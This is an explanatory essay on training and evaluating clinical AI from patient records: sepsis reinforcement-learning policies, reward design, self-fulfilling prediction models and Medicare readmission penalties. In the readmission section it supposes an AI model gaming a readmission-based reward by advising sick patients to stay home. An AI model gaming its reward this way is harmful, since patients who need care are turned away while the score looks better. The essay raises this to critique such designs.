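> weight = product, over every four-hour block, of (probability that the policy chooses the action given ÷ probability that doctors choose it)

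If the policy always picks a single action, one disagreement by the doctor reduces a patient's weight to zero. If doctors agree with the policy 60% of the time and a stay lasts 13 blocks, the chance that they agree throughout is 0.6¹³, or about one in 760. The AI Clinician's developers reduced the problem by letting the policy take other actions 1% of the time, which keeps every patient in the calculation but leaves many with tiny weights.

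Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had examined a similar sepsis system trained on the same Boston database in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight in the estimate of a policy's performance, and their stays averaged 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for the whole test set. With one version of importance sampling, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy, because the only patients who counted towards that estimate were those whose doctors had given neither, and they were the least ill.

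The trained policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because aggressively treated patients often died and the records had almost no similarly sick, untreated patients for comparison. Small technical choices also changed the policies. When the researchers repeated the sorting of patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

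Komorowski and colleagues also cited as evidence that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the AI's suggestions. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own system, but also for a policy that chose at random and one that never treated anyone. Most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients whose actual doses were far from the recommendation were mainly those who had received a lot of treatment because they were very ill.

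Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, partly because a zero-drug policy often scored better than doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the zero-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that the same bias could not explain their own policy's score, because that policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a fair answer to the charge that the system had learned to withhold treatment, but it does not show that the estimated benefit was real. They also described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

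*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) went further and declined to use such estimates for sepsis at all.

Later work has addressed narrower questions. *ABC'S of AI* discusses OVISS, a 2025 study that trained a model on more than 14,000 patients' records to learn when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. The study projected 19% lower odds of death if doctors had followed the model. This is more believable than a halving, but by a standard calculation, a hidden factor associated with about a 1.5-fold difference in both the use of vasopressin and the risk of death could explain the whole effect.

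A randomised trial can remove that doubt. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes how hospitals take turns using a low or a high threshold for starting vasopressin, so that researchers can compare deaths within 28 days. The protocol describes this as comparing two guidelines. A model trained on outcomes could help write guidelines by proposing a threshold for hospitals to test in such a trial.

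### Rewarding survival or stability

Even without confounding, survival is a poor training signal. Doctors may make a dozen or more dosing decisions for a sepsis patient, but the model receives only one number at the end. That number also depends on how robust or sick the patient was, so a patient may survive several bad decisions or die despite good ones.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, tried to give the model more frequent feedback. Their reward is

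> reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × intensity of treatment

Φ is a health score that rises as measurements such as blood pressure approach normal. It gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks over time, so a policy receives little reward for keeping a patient stable without improvement. γ is a discount factor like the AI Clinician's 0.99, and λ sets the penalty for heavy treatment. A language model writes the code for Φ. The researchers then choose among the candidate rewards, partly by how well each tracks survival and organ failure in the records.

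They trained policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis, and scored them on past records. Higher scores are better:

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiological measurements only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |
| Doctors' actual decisions | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |

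Xu and colleagues conclude that survival works better for checking a reward than as the reward itself. The reasoning is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. The scores come from another reward, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1, and don't measure how many patients survived, so a policy trained on survival can score lower and still keep more patients alive. For dialysis, survival alone scored about as well as medR, and the difference was far smaller than the uncertainty.

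Rewarding improvements in physiological measurements instead of survival is also risky, because these measurements are surrogate endpoints. In their reply to Jeter, Komorowski and colleagues defended the survival reward by citing trials in which better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels did not improve survival, and sometimes worsened it. Developers have to choose between survival, which is the right target but a noisy one, and physiological measurements, which provide information at every step but may favor the wrong treatment. Guideline adherence has the same strengths and weaknesses as the physiological measurements.

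### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can also predict outcomes accurately and still make treatment worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

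With invented figures, and equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumour, the result might be:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |
| Alive at six months, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| Model's ability to rank patients (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. AUC improves because the model's advice has shortened the lives of the patients it predicted would die early. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

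Checking calibration, or comparing predicted survival rates with actual ones, would reveal the change here, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a beneficial model can fail the same check if its use saves patients who were predicted to die. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after hospitals begin using it has not changed anyone's outcome. They recommend randomly assigning groups of clinicians to work with or without the model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

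Training a language model on patient records has the same problem. Records show how patients fared under the care they received, but a doctor needs to know how they would fare under each alternative.

### Readmission penalties

Outcome targets can also distort care, as the long dispute over American readmission penalties shows. In October 2012 Medicare began cutting payments to hospitals where too many patients returned within 30 days of leaving, and recorded readmissions fell. The penalties first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the maximum penalty later reached 3% of a hospital's Medicare payments.

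Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) studied about 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. Once the penalties began, deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose by an extra 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.40 points for pneumonia, compared with the earlier trend, but did not rise significantly for heart attacks. Most of the increase was among patients who died without returning to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed.

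Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion from similar Medicare data. They followed deaths month by month and found that deaths after discharge from heart failure had been climbing for years, and that the trend did not change direction when the government announced or introduced the penalties. Wadhera's study also contains evidence against a large harm, since deaths within 45 days of *admission* did not rise significantly beyond the earlier trend. Some patients who would have died in the hospital may instead have died in the weeks after discharge. The penalties may have caused harm, but this is unproven, and the case is weaker for heart attacks than for the other two conditions.

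The benefit is uncertain too. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) found that a change in billing standards had led hospitals to list more diagnoses on each bill. This made patients look sicker, which lowered the risk-adjusted readmission rate and accounted for nearly half of the apparent improvement.

The choice of which patient outcome to train on matters as much as the decision to train on outcomes. Readmissions, for example, are easier to manipulate than deaths because they depend partly on the hospital's decision to admit. An AI assistant rewarded for avoiding readmissions could raise its score by advising sick people to stay at home, and patients who died there would still count as not readmitted.

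### Combining guidelines and outcomes

Guidelines and outcomes fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. Developers can combine them in at least four ways:

| Design | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline sets hard limits, and outcomes decide among the remaining options | Dangerous treatments that look good in the records by chance | Every justified departure outside the limits |
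| The guideline is the default, and the model must give a reason for an exception | Careless departures | Time to review the reasons, which may sound better than they are |
| Adherence is one term in a reward that also includes outcomes | Long stretches of training with no useful feedback | An arbitrary choice of how much adherence is worth |
| The guideline supplies the training, and outcomes serve to validate the model | Scores that rise while patients do no better | Large trials, and a model that learns nothing beyond the guideline |

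Hard limits work best when they forbid treatments rather than require them. A model barred from giving a dangerous dose can still give less or none, but a model required to give beta-blockers before surgery would have repeated the guideline's mistake. Floris den Hengst and colleagues (2024) built guideline limits into a system for setting ventilators and estimated that it could lower 90-day mortality while keeping to settings that protect the lungs. Because their estimate came from past records, it has the same weaknesses as the sepsis estimates. The AI Clinician could choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often, a limit that excludes bizarre advice but still allows common errors.

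**A default with exceptions** resembles a formula that Weisenthal discusses:

> choose the π that maximises expected U − λ × (distance from usual practice)

With λ at zero, the model ignores what other doctors do, and with a very large λ it only imitates them. If the guideline replaces usual practice, the model departs from the guideline only when the expected gain is large enough. Outcome data could help set λ by showing how often departures are right. The most relevant evidence is about clinicians. Peers approved most of the exceptions that American doctors explained in writing, and reminder systems that required doctors to give a reason for ignoring advice improved care more than other reminder systems did. These findings may not apply to a language model, which has not met the patient and can write a fluent reason for almost anything.

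If guideline adherence is a term in the reward, developers must decide how much it counts relative to patient outcomes. Suppose survival earns +100 and death −100, and the model receives a bonus b for following the guideline. A departure that raises a patient's chance of survival by two percentage points is worth 0.02 × 200 = 4. If b is greater than 4, the model learns to follow the guideline even though more patients die. If b is close to zero, the bonus has little effect when outcomes are noisy. Multiplying the two terms, as GUIDER does with correct answers and reasoning, would not help much, because good care would then earn nothing whenever the patient died anyway. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) combines factors linked to mortality with indicators from sepsis guidelines in a single reward. It uses data to infer the reward instead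 of fixing it entirely by hand, which makes the weights less arbitrary but exposes them to the same confounding.

Of these designs, only **outcomes for validation** is close to something researchers have tried in randomised trials with patients, in the Chinese stroke trial and the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Neither trial tested a model trained on an adherence reward, but the same method would work for one and wouldn't rely on estimates from old records. However, such trials can need very large numbers of patients.

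Validation also loses its value if developers repeat it too often on the same data. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their policy and kept the one with the best conservative estimate on the Boston patients they had set aside. The best of 500 noisy estimates is probably high partly by luck, so they needed to test the chosen policy on patients from other hospitals. A company that checks every new version of an assistant against one set of outcome records, and releases whichever does best, is optimizing for those records and will need data from new patients to find out whether the assistant works.
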